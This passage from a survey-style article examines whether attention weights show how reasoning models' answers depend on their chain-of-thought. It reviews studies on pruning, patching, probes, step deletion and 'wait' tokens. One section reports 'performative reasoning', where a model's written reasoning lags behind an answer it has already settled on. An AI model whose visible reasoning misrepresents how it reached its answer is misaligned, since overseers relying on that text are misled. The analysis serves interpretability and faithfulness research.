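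Answer tokens gave a substantial share of their attention to the reasoning, though less than to the answer itself. The share was largest in certain heads in the middle layers. As the model wrote its answer, the attention of these "reasoning-focus heads" moved through the reasoning from beginning to end, forming a diagonal line in the attention map. The line often stopped near words such as "wait" or "alternatively", where the model had finished a solution and begun to check it. Sometimes several parallel lines appeared, apparently one for each solution or check.

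One would expect a diagonal line if the answer restates the solution step by step. The heads might be supplying the wording of the explanation while the final number comes from somewhere else. Some heads in the earliest layers also gave the reasoning a lot of attention in total, but mainly because it was long. They attended almost evenly to punctuation and prepositions.

Zhang and colleagues suggest using these heads to find the source of errors. In one problem, the correct answer was $6r^2 - 4r - 24$, but the model left out the constant and wrote "C is 0". One reasoning-focus head attended from these words to an earlier remark that "$0r^3$ is just 0, so we can ignore that". Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model had confused the constant with the $r^3$ term. But the combined expression already appeared in the trace as $0r^3 + 6r^2 - 4r$, without the −24. "C is 0" follows from that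 expression, so the mistake probably happened earlier. Zhang and colleagues did not test their explanation by suppressing the remark, and the head may just have attended to a nearby passage about something being zero.

They did run an intervention on a simpler task, with pairs of questions such as "Considering sides of pentagon, which is correct: 5 or 6?" and the same question about a hexagon. They gave both traces the same length and closing phrase, then copied the model's internal vector at one token from one run into the other (activation patching). On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model switches to the other run's answer, patching the vector at the token that stated the conclusion had an effect of up to about 0.5 in their main example. If the model was equally confident in both runs, 0.5 would leave it undecided.

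The experiment shows that information can pass from a conclusion in the reasoning to the answer. The transfer happened in the middle layers, roughly where the reasoning-focus heads are. But Zhang and colleagues patched the residual stream and did not switch off the heads, so the overlap is only circumstantial evidence that these heads carry the information. The task also tests little more than copying a stated conclusion. The effect was larger when the reasoning put its conclusion in the same "boxed" notation as the answer, which would make copying easier.

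### A skewed distribution of attention

In *Dynamic Thinking-Token Selection for Efficient Reasoning in Large Reasoning Models*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) wanted to save memory by discarding reasoning tokens that aren't needed for the answer. They scored each reasoning token by summing the attention it received from all the answer tokens across every head and layer. In a trace of more than 12,000 tokens, only 21.1% scored above the mean. They took this to mean that most of the reasoning had little influence on the answer.

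That conclusion doesn't follow from the distribution. When a few tokens receive much more attention than the rest, most tokens can be below the mean and still receive a large share of the total. For example, if 20 tokens in a 100-token trace receive 2% of the attention each and the other 80 receive 0.75% each, the mean is 1%. Only 20% of the tokens are above the mean, but the other 80% receive 60% of the attention.

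A token can be essential even if the answer pays almost no attention to it. For example, a calculation early in the trace may produce a number that the model later repeats in a summary. The answer then needs to attend only to the summary, although the number came from the calculation. The score also ignores the value vectors, so it has the same problems as any other attention weight.

Guo and colleagues therefore tested the ranking by giving the model the question and only the most attended reasoning tokens, then having it answer directly. With about 30% of the tokens, accuracy was close to that with the full trace, and much better than with 30% chosen at random or from the bottom of the ranking. The model processed the selected tokens afresh, so their representations could not include information from the deleted ones. This is good evidence that the selected text was sufficient for writing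 the answer.

It is weaker evidence that the other 70% of the trace was unimportant. The selected tokens may include statements of the answer, which the model would only have to copy. The model also had the full trace available when it wrote those tokens, so it may have needed the deleted text to produce them.

In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) deleted every step that was enough by itself to give the answer, so that the model couldn't just copy it. They also cut each trace at the earliest point that was enough for a correct answer, because models often settle on an answer well before they stop reasoning (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, 2026). They then removed the remaining steps one at a time, leaving a step out only if the model could still answer without it. For a 7-billion-parameter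 distilled R1 model on one set of math problems, 27.0% of the steps remained when gradients determined the order of removal, compared with 29.2% when the order was random.

Small sufficient subsets are therefore fairly easy to find by trial and error, even without a good ranking. Several subsets may be enough for the same answer, in which case finding one doesn't show that the model relied on those steps. When a language model ranked the steps by reading the text, 41.4% of them remained, which is worse than random order. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) also cautions against judging from the text, because it finds that self-checking steps can look equally important when they are not.

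### Discarding tokens while the model is still reasoning

Guo and colleagues also discarded tokens during the reasoning, which tests whether later steps need them. Because the answer does not exist yet, they trained a small network to predict how much attention each token would receive from the answer. When the memory was full, the model kept the question, the most recent 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, and the older reasoning tokens with the highest predicted attention. The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks.

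| Older reasoning tokens kept | Distilled Llama-8B | Distilled Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 61.6% | 65.5% |
| Highest predicted attention | 61.9% | 65.3% |
| None | 59.6% | 63.5% |
| Random selection | 42.2% | 61.9% |
| Lowest predicted attention | 39.8% | 57.6% |

Keeping the selected tokens worked as well as keeping everything. But keeping no older reasoning tokens was only about two percentage points worse, so the selected tokens added little beyond what the question and the recent text provided. One likely reason is that models restate their intermediate results as they go.

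Keeping the least attended tokens was much worse than keeping none, by almost 20 points in the Llama model. Guo and colleagues see this as evidence that their predictor identifies the critical tokens. It also contradicts their claim that the remaining tokens "contribute negligibly", since tokens without influence could not make the results so much worse. Tokens that receive little attention in the full trace can evidently still have influence once the surrounding tokens are gone.

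In *Think Clearly*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a similar method to make models more accurate. Every 100 to 200 tokens, they inserted a message telling the model that time was up and that it should summarize, followed by the token that marks the end of thinking. They recorded how much attention this token gave to each earlier reasoning token. They then deleted the least attended tokens, starting with those in the least attended steps. Finally, they removed the message and let the model continue.

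Average accuracy on six math benchmarks rose from 57.9% to 63.4% for the distilled Qwen-7B model, and from 52.6% to 55.9% for Llama-8B. The gains were largest on competition problems. Choi and colleagues also deleted tokens at random from the Qwen model's traces to test whether attention was responsible for the gains.

| Tokens deleted | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.7% | 23.3% |
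| Random | 36.7% | 33.3% |
| Least attended by the end-of-thinking token | 46.7% | 36.7% |

Each of these competitions has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. On AIME 2025, the model solved three more problems with random deletion than with no deletion, and only one more than that when tokens were chosen by attention. On AIME 2024, it solved three more with attention-based deletion than with random deletion. These samples are too small to establish how much of the benefit came from choosing the right tokens.

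The length limit may also have contributed. Choi and colleagues stopped each response at 8,192 tokens. With a limit of 16,384, Guo and colleagues measured 52.0% and 35.3% for the same Qwen model without any deletion. Deleting tokens might have helped partly by getting the model to finish within the limit, whether or not the deleted text had distracted it.

In both methods, the remaining tokens keep the keys and values that the model computed before the deletion, and these can contain information from the deleted tokens. A model that still answers correctly may have access to some of that information, even though it can no longer attend to the deleted positions. Deleting tokens from memory is therefore a weaker test than having the model process the shortened text from the start.

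### When the test changes the computation

Every intervention in these studies puts the model in an unusual situation. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that attention suppression relies on the model still working normally when it can't attend to a sentence that is in its text. The predictions may change because of the disruption alone, as they may when words are erased from a text.

When researchers block a token, softmax redistributes its weight to the others. In the first section's example, blocking the first token would raise the other two weights from 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.73 and 0.27. The measured effect therefore combines the loss of one token with a larger contribution from the rest. Suppression, like AtMan, can also underestimate a sentence's importance if later sentences repeat what it said.

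Resampling avoids these problems, since the model writes every continuation normally. But it measures what would have happened along other paths, so a step the model actually used can score near zero if the model would have reached the answer anyway. The estimates are also unreliable when few of the 100 continuations begin with a sentence that differs in meaning.

A model may also respond to an intervention by computing its answer differently. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) tested this by having OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers. A typical trace for 111 + 435 includes the steps "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541". The researchers changed the second 511 to 611 and checked whether the model continued with 641, which follows from the altered number, or with the original 541.

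For this step, the model followed the altered number only 21.1% of the time, which on its own suggests that it mostly did not use what it had written. Kang and colleagues then repeated the test while forcing the model to use attention weights recorded from other addition problems. The model followed the altered number 73.3% of the time with weights from unaltered traces, but only 14.7% of the time with weights from traces that contained a similar alteration, so imposing recorded weights did not by itself cause the increase.

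The alteration had apparently shifted attention away from the faulty number. In an ordinary run, the model may well depend on the number it wrote and use other information only when that number looks wrong. When Kang and colleagues let the model continue freely after such changes, it explicitly corrected the error in 44 of the 60 continuations they checked by hand.

Forcing the attention weights prevents corrections that the model would normally make, so the 73.3% is not its natural rate of reliance either. The experiment covers one model and one easy task, in which the model could often compute the sum without its trace. But it gives direct evidence that attention patterns can determine whether a reasoning step influences the next one. It also complicates comparing attention with influence, because the attention weights come from an undisturbed run and the measured effect comes from a disturbed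 one, in which the model may attend to different tokens.

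## How reasoning tokens come to have little influence on the answer

A reasoning trace can have little influence on the final answer for at least five reasons:

- The answer tokens give the trace little attention.
- The answer tokens attend to the trace, but what it supplies is small or cancels out.
- The model settled on its answer before it had written most of the trace.
- A few tokens, such as the last number, carry everything the answer needs.
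- The prompt is enough to determine the answer without the trace.

Several of these causes can be present at once, since a model that can answer from the prompt may also settle on its answer early. But they differ in what they imply about whether the reasoning was useful. If the answer depends only on the last number in the trace, the earlier steps may still have been essential for finding that number, whereas if the prompt was enough, the model didn't need those steps. Getting the same answer after deleting a step doesn't distinguish between these cases.

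### Attention to latent thoughts

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) compared attention with causal effect in latent reasoning models. Such a model feeds its own internal vector back in as the next input instead of writing a word. Later tokens can attend to these "latent thoughts" as they would to written reasoning.

Aswal and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 small with six latent thoughts, which are vectors fed back into the model. The tasks were following links between concepts (graph-hopping) and solving school math problems. The Coconut model learned by replacing written steps with latent ones in stages, while CODI learned to compress written reasoning. One control model used fixed "pause" tokens in place of the latent thoughts, and the other was a Coconut model whose training mixed up the stages.

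For each model, they measured how much the token just before the answer attended to the thoughts, averaged over all layers and heads. They then removed the thoughts and measured accuracy again.

| Model | Attention to thoughts, graph-hopping | Graph-hopping accuracy, with and without thoughts | Math accuracy, with and without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | Little | 98.0%, 97.8% | 35.7%, 7.7% |
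| CODI | Little | 80.0%, 80.0% | 41.8%, 25.6% |
| Pause tokens | Substantial | 95.4%, 95.6% | 26.4%, 21.4% |
| Coconut, mixed stages | Substantial | 96.0%, 91.8% | 30.8%, 39.1% |

On graph-hopping, Coconut and CODI attended little to their latent thoughts and did no worse without them. The pause-token model did attend to its thoughts, but it also did no worse without them. On the math problems, all four models attended considerably to their thoughts, but the effect of removing them ranged from a loss of 28 percentage points to a gain of 8. Even ordinary GPT-2, which had never learned to use latent thoughts, attended to them when the researchers inserted them.

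The experiment doesn't establish why the pause-token model's attention had no effect on graph-hopping. The thoughts may have contributed little to the heads' outputs, or later layers may not have used what the thoughts added. Contribution weights could help test the first possibility. One clue is that the thoughts barely changed from one step to the next in this model, so they can't have held a series of different intermediate results.

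A model might also use its thoughts when they are present and reach the answer another way when they are missing. To test this, Aswal and colleagues ran each model on a different problem and copied in the thoughts from the original problem. On graph-hopping, this did almost nothing to restore the original output. On the math problems, it had a strong effect in both Coconut models and in CODI. The mixed-stage Coconut model was therefore strongly influenced by thoughts that made it less accurate.

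For written reasoning, there is less direct evidence that answers neglect the trace. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) found, on only 15 problems, that the final answer token of a small distilled R1 model gave 29% of its attention to the reasoning and 71% to the question. The 71% may include a lot of attention to the first token, which is usually an attention sink and carries little information. The remaining 29% is also more than enough for the model to read a result from the reasoning.

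### When the model settles on an answer early

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tried to find out when DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B settle on an answer. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly test recall, and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps. At many points in each trace, they predicted the model's final answer in three ways:

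- A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's internal vectors, predicted it from the trace so far.
- The researchers cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once.
- Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and reported which answer it pointed to, if any.

If the probe and the forced answers correctly predict the model's final choice well before the reader can, the model has information about that choice that isn't apparent from its text. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, and the reader caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy started much lower and rose gradually for all three.

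They summarized this as the average difference between how fast the probe's accuracy rose and how fast the reader's did. A value near zero means the text revealed the answer at about the same pace as the internal vectors.

| Model | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The contrast is clear for R1 but weaker for GPT-OSS, whose figure for the harder questions is still about half its figure for the easier ones. Forced answers gave a similar pattern.

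In one MMLU trace, R1 wrote that it needed to recall what "New World Order" meant and went through all four options three times, although the probe's confidence in the final answer was above 90% from the first step. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence started at 90% or higher and never fell below 90%. But high confidence doesn't always mean the answer is settled. On a question about Python, the probe's confidence in one option rose to 90%, but R1 then wrote that the question was about Python 3 rather than Python 2 and changed its answer.

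An accurate probe shows that information about the answer is present, not that the model is using it. The forced answers are stronger evidence, because the model itself produces them. Early stopping also worked fairly well. When Boppana and colleagues ended R1's reasoning as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence, they kept 97% of its accuracy on MMLU and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% kept the same share of accuracy and saved half the tokens. (The paper's abstract gives savings of 80% and 30%.)

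Models do not always commit to an answer early. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) conclude in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* that models solving multi-step arithmetic problems work out the answer as they write the reasoning.

### Copying the last number

Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, studied how three small models (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B) get from a finished trace to an answer. Liu took school math problems that each model had solved, edited the traces, added the marker that comes before the answer and let the model continue. The table shows how often the models gave the correct answer.

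| Trace given to the model | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100% | 99.6% | 60.4% |
| Intermediate numbers wrong, final answer correct | 100% | 99.1% | 58.0% |
| Intermediate numbers correct, final answer wrong | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| Correct steps, cut off before the answer | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |
| No trace | 10.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |

The rows use slightly different sets of problems, and Gemma did poorly even with unchanged traces because the test format didn't suit it. Still, in all three models, accuracy depended much more on whether the trace ended with a correct answer to copy than on whether its intermediate numbers were correct.

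Qwen could make some use of the steps. It solved 40% of the problems when the trace stopped before the answer, compared with 11% without a trace. About three quarters of the problems that the models solved from cut-off traces needed only one more calculation. But when the trace contained a wrong final answer, Qwen nearly always copied it.

The models copied a number at the end more often when the text presented it as the answer. When Liu added a wrong number after the correct one, Qwen and Llama copied it 87% to 95% of the time if it was presented this way, and 45% and 26% of the time, respectively, if it stood alone.

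Attention helped identify the heads involved, but only in some models. Liu ranked heads by how much attention they gave to the correct answer in the trace. Removing the top five lowered Llama's accuracy from 99% to 79%, while removing five random heads made no difference. In Qwen, removing the top five had no effect, and accuracy collapsed only after about 17 heads had been removed.

Larger models copied the wrong number less often. Qwen-7B did so 9.5% of the time, and Llama-8B did so between 4.5% and 31.7% of the time, depending on the number. Llama-8B lost about 20 percentage points of accuracy when the intermediate numbers were wrong and the final answer was correct, so it did not rely only on the last number.

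Liu also let the small models write their own traces, and their wrong answers matched the last number in the trace 90% to 96% of the time. Liu counts this as further evidence of a shortcut, but a model that used every step and made one mistake would also end its trace with the wrong result and then repeat it. The editing experiments show that the answer depends directly on the last number, but they don't test whether the model needed the earlier steps to produce that number.

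### Deleting one step at a time

To find out how often individual steps matter, Basu and Chakraborty deleted one sentence of a trace at a time and checked whether the answer changed. Step necessity is the share of deletions that changed the answer. They also measured sufficiency, which is how often the model reached its original answer when given a single sentence on its own. Neither test requires access to a model's internals, so the researchers could include commercial models among the 16 they studied.

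| Model | Necessity, film reviews | Sufficiency, film reviews | Necessity, math | Sufficiency, math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8% | 96.7% | 3.6% | 93.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

A model may need its reasoning even when deleting a step rarely changes the answer, because the steps may repeat one another or the model may copy an answer stated elsewhere in the trace. Basu and Chakraborty therefore also had models answer without reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.2 classified film reviews about as accurately either way, so for that task the prompt was enough. On math, reasoning raised its accuracy by 55 percentage points, although fewer than 4% of deletions changed its answer.

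Basu and Chakraborty call the second pattern "scaffolding" and conclude that the steps are interchangeable. But Liu's copying shortcut could produce the same result whenever a trace states its answer.

Two independent routes to an answer are enough to explain necessity as low as GPT-5.4's 0.1%. If each route leads to the answer by itself, deleting a step from one of them never changes the answer, and the necessity is zero. Basu and Chakraborty argue instead that redundancy can't explain so low a figure. They reason that if a model has *k* independent routes, deleting a step disrupts at most 1/*k* of them, so GPT-5.4 would need 1,000 routes.

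Some of the high-necessity results are also doubtful. Given a single sentence of reasoning, o4-mini matched its original label for a film review only 1.6% of the time. With two possible labels, random guessing would match about half the time. The most likely explanation is that o4-mini often returned no usable answer and the test counted this as a change. Kimi-K2.5's score of 3% on film reviews without reasoning has the same problem. A model that couldn't do the task should still score about 50%, so the low score doesn't prove Basu and Chakraborty's conclusion that Kimi-K2.5 can't do the task without reasoning.

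The low-necessity results are more reliable, since high sufficiency means the models were returning usable answers. Basu and Chakraborty attribute high necessity to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, but they classified Grok-4 as lacking such training partly because its necessity was low, so that part of the argument is circular.

### Attention to shuffled traces

A model could attend to a reasoning trace because of its content or merely because of its position. To distinguish these, Basu and Chakraborty compared attention on the original trace with attention after shuffling its sentences. They treated a gap of at least 7 percentage points as a sign that the model was responding to the content. DeepSeek-R1 had gaps of 7 to 19 points on four of five tasks, and Qwen3-8B had gaps of 7 to 15 points on four. The much smaller Qwen3-0.6B had gaps of 0 to 6 points.

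The comparison is a useful control, but a small gap doesn't show that attention depends only on position. Shuffling leaves each sentence intact, so a head that attends to a certain number or phrase could do so in either version. Qwen3-0.6B had a gap of zero on math, yet deleting a step changed its answer 55% of the time. Conversely, Basu and Chakraborty found that Qwen3-8B responded to the content of its traces even where the steps had little effect on the answer. The attention gap is therefore a poor substitute for deleting steps.

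### The dispute over "wait"

Reasoning models often write words such as "wait" and "hmm" before checking or changing their work. Researchers disagree about whether models need these words. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) blocked them with little loss of accuracy in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that a similar intervention significantly reduced accuracy in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*.

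| | Ding and colleagues | Qian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | One distilled R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters | Reasoning models from a group with 7 to 70 billion parameters |
| Blocked tokens | "Wait", "hmm", "hold on", "alternatively", "maybe", "however", "but", "okay" | Varying numbers of tokens linked to the correct answer |
| Effect on math accuracy | From 41.5% to 40.9% on average | Significant loss, shown only in a chart |

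Ding and colleagues chose their words by meaning, while Qian and colleagues looked for points where the model's internal vector had unusually high estimated mutual information with the correct answer. The tokens at these peaks included "Hmm" and "Wait", but also common words such as "So", "Let" and "The". Blocking ordinary words could hurt a model simply by making it harder to write normally.

As a control, Qian and colleagues blocked the same number of randomly chosen tokens, which had little effect. But most tokens in a model's vocabulary are rare, so a random selection may contain few that the model would have used. A better control would block words that are as common as the reflection words but unrelated to reflection. Models also wrote substitutes for blocked words, such as "But wait" when they couldn't write "Wait". Accuracy sometimes rose as the researchers blocked more tokens.

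The result of Ding and colleagues depends on a limit of 8,192 tokens per response. Blocking the words made responses about a third shorter, so more of them finished in time. On the MATH500 benchmark, the share of failures due to excessive reflection or running out of space fell from 86% to 37%, but accuracy did not improve. If these are shares of all failures, other errors rose from about 3% of the problems to 14%. The words may therefore have been preventing mistakes, at a cost in length that canceled out the benefit. (The paper reports average accuracies of 43.9% and 44.0%, but its six benchmark scores average 41.5% and 40.9%.)

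*Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) also argues for blocking such words. The researchers listed the 15 most frequent keywords from 32 runs of the model QwQ-32B on competition problems. The three studies used different lists, so "thinking token" means something different in each.

Blocking a word also changes everything the model writes afterwards. These experiments therefore measure the value of pausing to reconsider, not how much a "wait" already in the text influences the answer through attention. A "wait" could have almost no direct effect on the answer and still lead the model to check its work and find an error.

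The value of such a check probably depends on how certain the model already is. Boppana and colleagues counted reconsiderations, sudden realizations and backtracking in R1's MMLU traces. These made up 2.0% of the steps in traces where the probe was confident throughout and 4.5% in the others. This difference doesn't support the abstract's claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in confidence. The researchers also found no consistent link between when a model wrote such a step and when the probe's prediction changed.

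### Useful tokens with uninformative text

Reasoning tokens can help a model even when their wording doesn't matter. The pause tokens that Aswal and colleagues used are the same for every problem, so the tokens themselves contain no information about any particular problem. But the model computes new internal vectors at those positions and can use them when processing later tokens. In a version based on Llama-3.2-1B, removing the pause tokens lowered accuracy on math problems from 26.8% to 3.9%. Some of this drop may be because the model had learned to expect the pause tokens, but the result shows that tokens without informative text can still have a large influence.

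Rewording a reasoning step and deleting it test different things. If rewording leaves the answer unchanged, the model may still need the extra computation that takes place at that step.

### Easy and hard questions

A model can depend on its reasoning for one question and not for another. Basu and Chakraborty wrote short artificial reviews with either a single clue to the reviewer's opinion or conflicting clues, such as "terrible acting but beautiful story". When the clues conflicted, step necessity rose from 3% to 35% for Claude Opus, from 8% to 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 18% to 30% for GPT-OSS-120B. These models apparently needed more of their reasoning when they had to weigh clues against each other.

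Difficulty also depends on the model. On the same MMLU questions, Boppana and colleagues could use a probe to predict the full-size R1's answers early in the trace. For the distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half. A large model may recall an answer that a small one has to work out, so testing a model on questions it finds easy can make its reasoning look less important than it would be on questions it finds hard.

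## Training attention directly

Ordinary training scores only a model's output, not where it attends, so the queries and keys change in whatever way improves that score. Researchers can also add a loss or reward computed from the attention weights. This requires a target for the weights, such as words that people have marked or the attention of a model that has seen the solution.

### Attention patterns that labels can't teach

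Coser, Zollo and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* that, on some tasks, ordinary training teaches a transformer very little about where to attend. Their models classified long sequences, such as film reviews split into characters or images read pixel by pixel. A model trained only on labels reached 50% accuracy on the CIFAR10 image dataset. When the model first learned to fill in hidden parts of the same images, with no additional data, it reached 72%. The same method raised accuracy on film reviews from 65% to 89%.

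Much of the difference comes from the attention parameters. In four of the five tasks, freezing them at their random starting values did not reduce the accuracy of label-only training. In the fifth, where the model must decide whether a path connects two points, accuracy fell from 67% to 50%, no better than guessing. In one-layer models for CIFAR10, copying only the query and key matrices from the pretrained model raised accuracy from 48.6% to 60.7%, about as much as copying everything (60.3%). Copying everything except those two matrices gave 50.2%.

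To explain this, Coser and colleagues analyze a simplified attention layer. It reads *L* tokens, $X_1$ to $X_L$, which are random vectors with a mean of zero. The attention score for tokens *i* and *j* is $\alpha\Delta_{ij}$, where $\Delta$ is a fixed pattern, such as a preference for nearby positions, and $\alpha$ is the only number that training can change. At $\alpha = 0$, every token attends equally to all tokens. The output at each position is the weighted sum of the $X_j$, and the classifier receives only the average of these outputs. The proposition states that if each column of $\Delta$ sums to zero, then

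$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}'(0) = 0, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}'(0) = -\frac{1}{L^2}\sum_{i,j}\bar\Delta_{ij}\,C_{ij}$$

Both derivatives are with respect to $\alpha$. The label loss can be any function of the average output and the label, while the reconstruction loss is the squared distance between each output and the original token. $C_{ij}$ is the expected dot product of $X_i$ and $X_j$, and $\bar\Delta$ is $\Delta$ with each row's mean subtracted. Training on the label loss therefore neither raises nor lowers $\alpha$, while training on the reconstruction loss raises it if the pattern links positions whose tokens tend to be similar.

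The labels have no effect because the average output depends only on how much attention each token receives in total, not on which tokens it comes from. Suppose two tokens each split their attention evenly between themselves and the other, then shift to giving 0.9 to themselves and 0.1 to the other. Each still receives a total of 1, so the average output is still $(X_1 + X_2)/2$ and the classifier's prediction doesn't change. But each output is now closer to its own token, so the reconstruction loss falls. Coser and colleagues also prove a version in which tokens can't attend to themselves, which rules out this kind of copying.

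The result holds only under restrictive assumptions. The attention scores don't depend on the tokens' content, the layer has no residual stream or feed-forward network, and attention is exactly even, whereas a real model starts slightly away from even attention. The result also depends on averaging the outputs. A language model trained to predict every next token has a separate loss at each position, which is more like the reconstruction loss. The proposition therefore offers one reason why a classifier can fail to learn attention from labels, but Coser and colleagues don't present it as the full explanation.

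### How a loss on attention reaches the weights

Even when the output loss does affect attention, it does so indirectly. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning?*, make this argument about models that process both images and text. Take one head with attention weights $a_j$, value vectors $v_j$ and output $o = \sum_j a_j v_j$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the output loss with respect to $o$. If researchers add a loss $R$ on the attention weights, with strength $\lambda$, the gradient for each weight is

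$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_j} = v_j \cdot g + \lambda\,\frac{\partial R}{\partial a_j}$$

The first term depends on the token's value vector and on everything the model computes after this head, while the second term depends on neither. If the value vector is close to zero, or what the head adds has little effect on later layers, the first term is close to zero.

The softmax adds another obstacle. The gradient of the output loss with respect to the attention score $s_j$ is $a_j\,(v_j - o)\cdot g$, which is proportional to the token's current weight $a_j$. A token with a weight of 0.001 therefore gets very little gradient from the output loss, even if attending to it would help a lot.

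Whether a loss on attention avoids this depends on its form. Suppose the target weight for that token is 0.3. If $R$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the attention weights from the target, its gradient with respect to the token's score is the current weight minus the target weight, or −0.299. With the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which several of the methods below use, the gradient is only about −0.003 if the other tokens' weights are already in the right proportions to one another.

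Training the attention weights more directly is useful only if the target is good. Since $R$ doesn't involve the output, a model might also match the target without relying more on the tokens it now attends to. Many methods apply the loss to the average of several heads, so the individual heads can still differ. For example, two heads that each attend to a different token have the same average as two heads that each split their attention evenly between those two tokens.

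### Human rationales

An obvious target for training a text classifier's attention is the human rationale, the words an annotator marked as the reason for a label. In *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025) used rationales to make attention maps more plausible. They used BiLSTM classifiers like those in the 2019 dispute because preliminary experiments with BERT-like models suggested they were unlikely to find a single layer or head with plausible attention.

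Training the softmax weights directly on the rationales did not work in these models. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the two are different kinds of numbers. Each word's mark is either 0 or 1, but attention weights must sum to one, so five marked words can't all have a weight near 1. They instead applied a sigmoid to each attention score, $\beta_i = \sigma(s_i)$, which allows any number of words to have a value near 1. They then measured the overlap between these values and the marks $r_i$ with a Jaccard loss:

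$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{att}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \beta_i r_i}{\sum_i \beta_i + \sum_i r_i - \sum_i \beta_i r_i}$$

The paper prints only the fraction, but training has to increase the overlap, so the loss must be one minus the fraction. Annotators leave most words unmarked, so a loss averaged over all words would mainly reward low values on unmarked words. The Jaccard loss avoids this. The full training loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{att}}$, and the classifier still predicts with the softmax weights. If a text has two marked words with scores of 3 and eight unmarked words with scores of −3, the overlap is 0.80, and the softmax gives the marked words 99% of the weight.

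This supervision made attention more plausible on all three datasets, which covered hate speech, restaurant reviews and pairs of sentences. Classification was about as good as before on the first two but got worse on the sentence pairs, where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from the other. Nguyen and colleagues blame the annotation instructions, which led annotators to leave out words the sentences shared. A model may need to attend to those words to compare the sentences.

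A loss that rewards concentrated attention and needs no rationales also improved plausibility, but at one setting it lowered the F1 score on sentence pairs from 0.815 to about 0.793. In an example at that setting, the model attended to only one word in each sentence, and in the first sentence that word was "with".

More plausible attention doesn't necessarily make a better classifier. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, tested this on BERT and a related transformer, DeBERTa. They trained some models to attend to human rationales and others to attend to the same number of randomly chosen words, avoiding the rationales where possible. Earlier studies had not included this control. One of the losses they compared was the mean squared error:

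$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(a_t - h_t)^2$$

Here $a_t$ is the model's attention to token *t*, and $h_t$ is the target. The target is the softmax of the marks, so it favors marked words rather weakly. In "I hate this movie", with only "hate" marked, the target is 0.48 for "hate" and 0.17 for each of the other words. A marked word gets 2.7 times the weight of an unmarked one, so ten marked words in a 200-word review would together get only about 13% of the target attention.

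Attention training improved accuracy most when the models had only 100 or 200 labeled examples. For most datasets, it also helped on texts from other sources. But training attention toward random words often helped as much as training it toward rationales. Herrewijnen and colleagues suspect that the additional loss acts as noise and makes it harder for a model to memorize its training data. To test this, they shuffled the labels, so that a model could do well only by memorizing. Models without attention training began to overfit after about 100 steps (BERT) or 70 steps (DeBERTa), while models trained with either kind of target did not.

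Rationales had a clearer advantage when the training data contained a misleading clue. The researchers changed the punctuation in some of 500 film reviews so that positive reviews had exclamation points and negative ones had question marks. They tested the models on unaltered reviews and on reviews with the marks swapped. The table shows F1 scores when 75% of the training reviews contained the clue.

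| Model and attention loss | Attention target | Unaltered reviews | Swapped punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, mean squared error | None | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| | Random words | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| | Human rationales | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| DeBERTa, mean absolute error | None | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| | Random words | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| | Human rationales | 0.94 | 0.37 |

With rationales, BERT learned much more from the wording of the reviews and could use it when the punctuation gave no clue. But it still got almost every review with swapped punctuation wrong, so it continued to rely on the clue whenever it was present. Training on random words also drew attention away from the altered punctuation marks, which were never among those words, so this shift alone was not enough to produce the gain. The advantage of rationales over random words disappeared with a loss that only requires marked words to outrank unmarked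 ones. With that loss, BERT scored 0.76 on unaltered reviews with rationales and 0.77 with random words.

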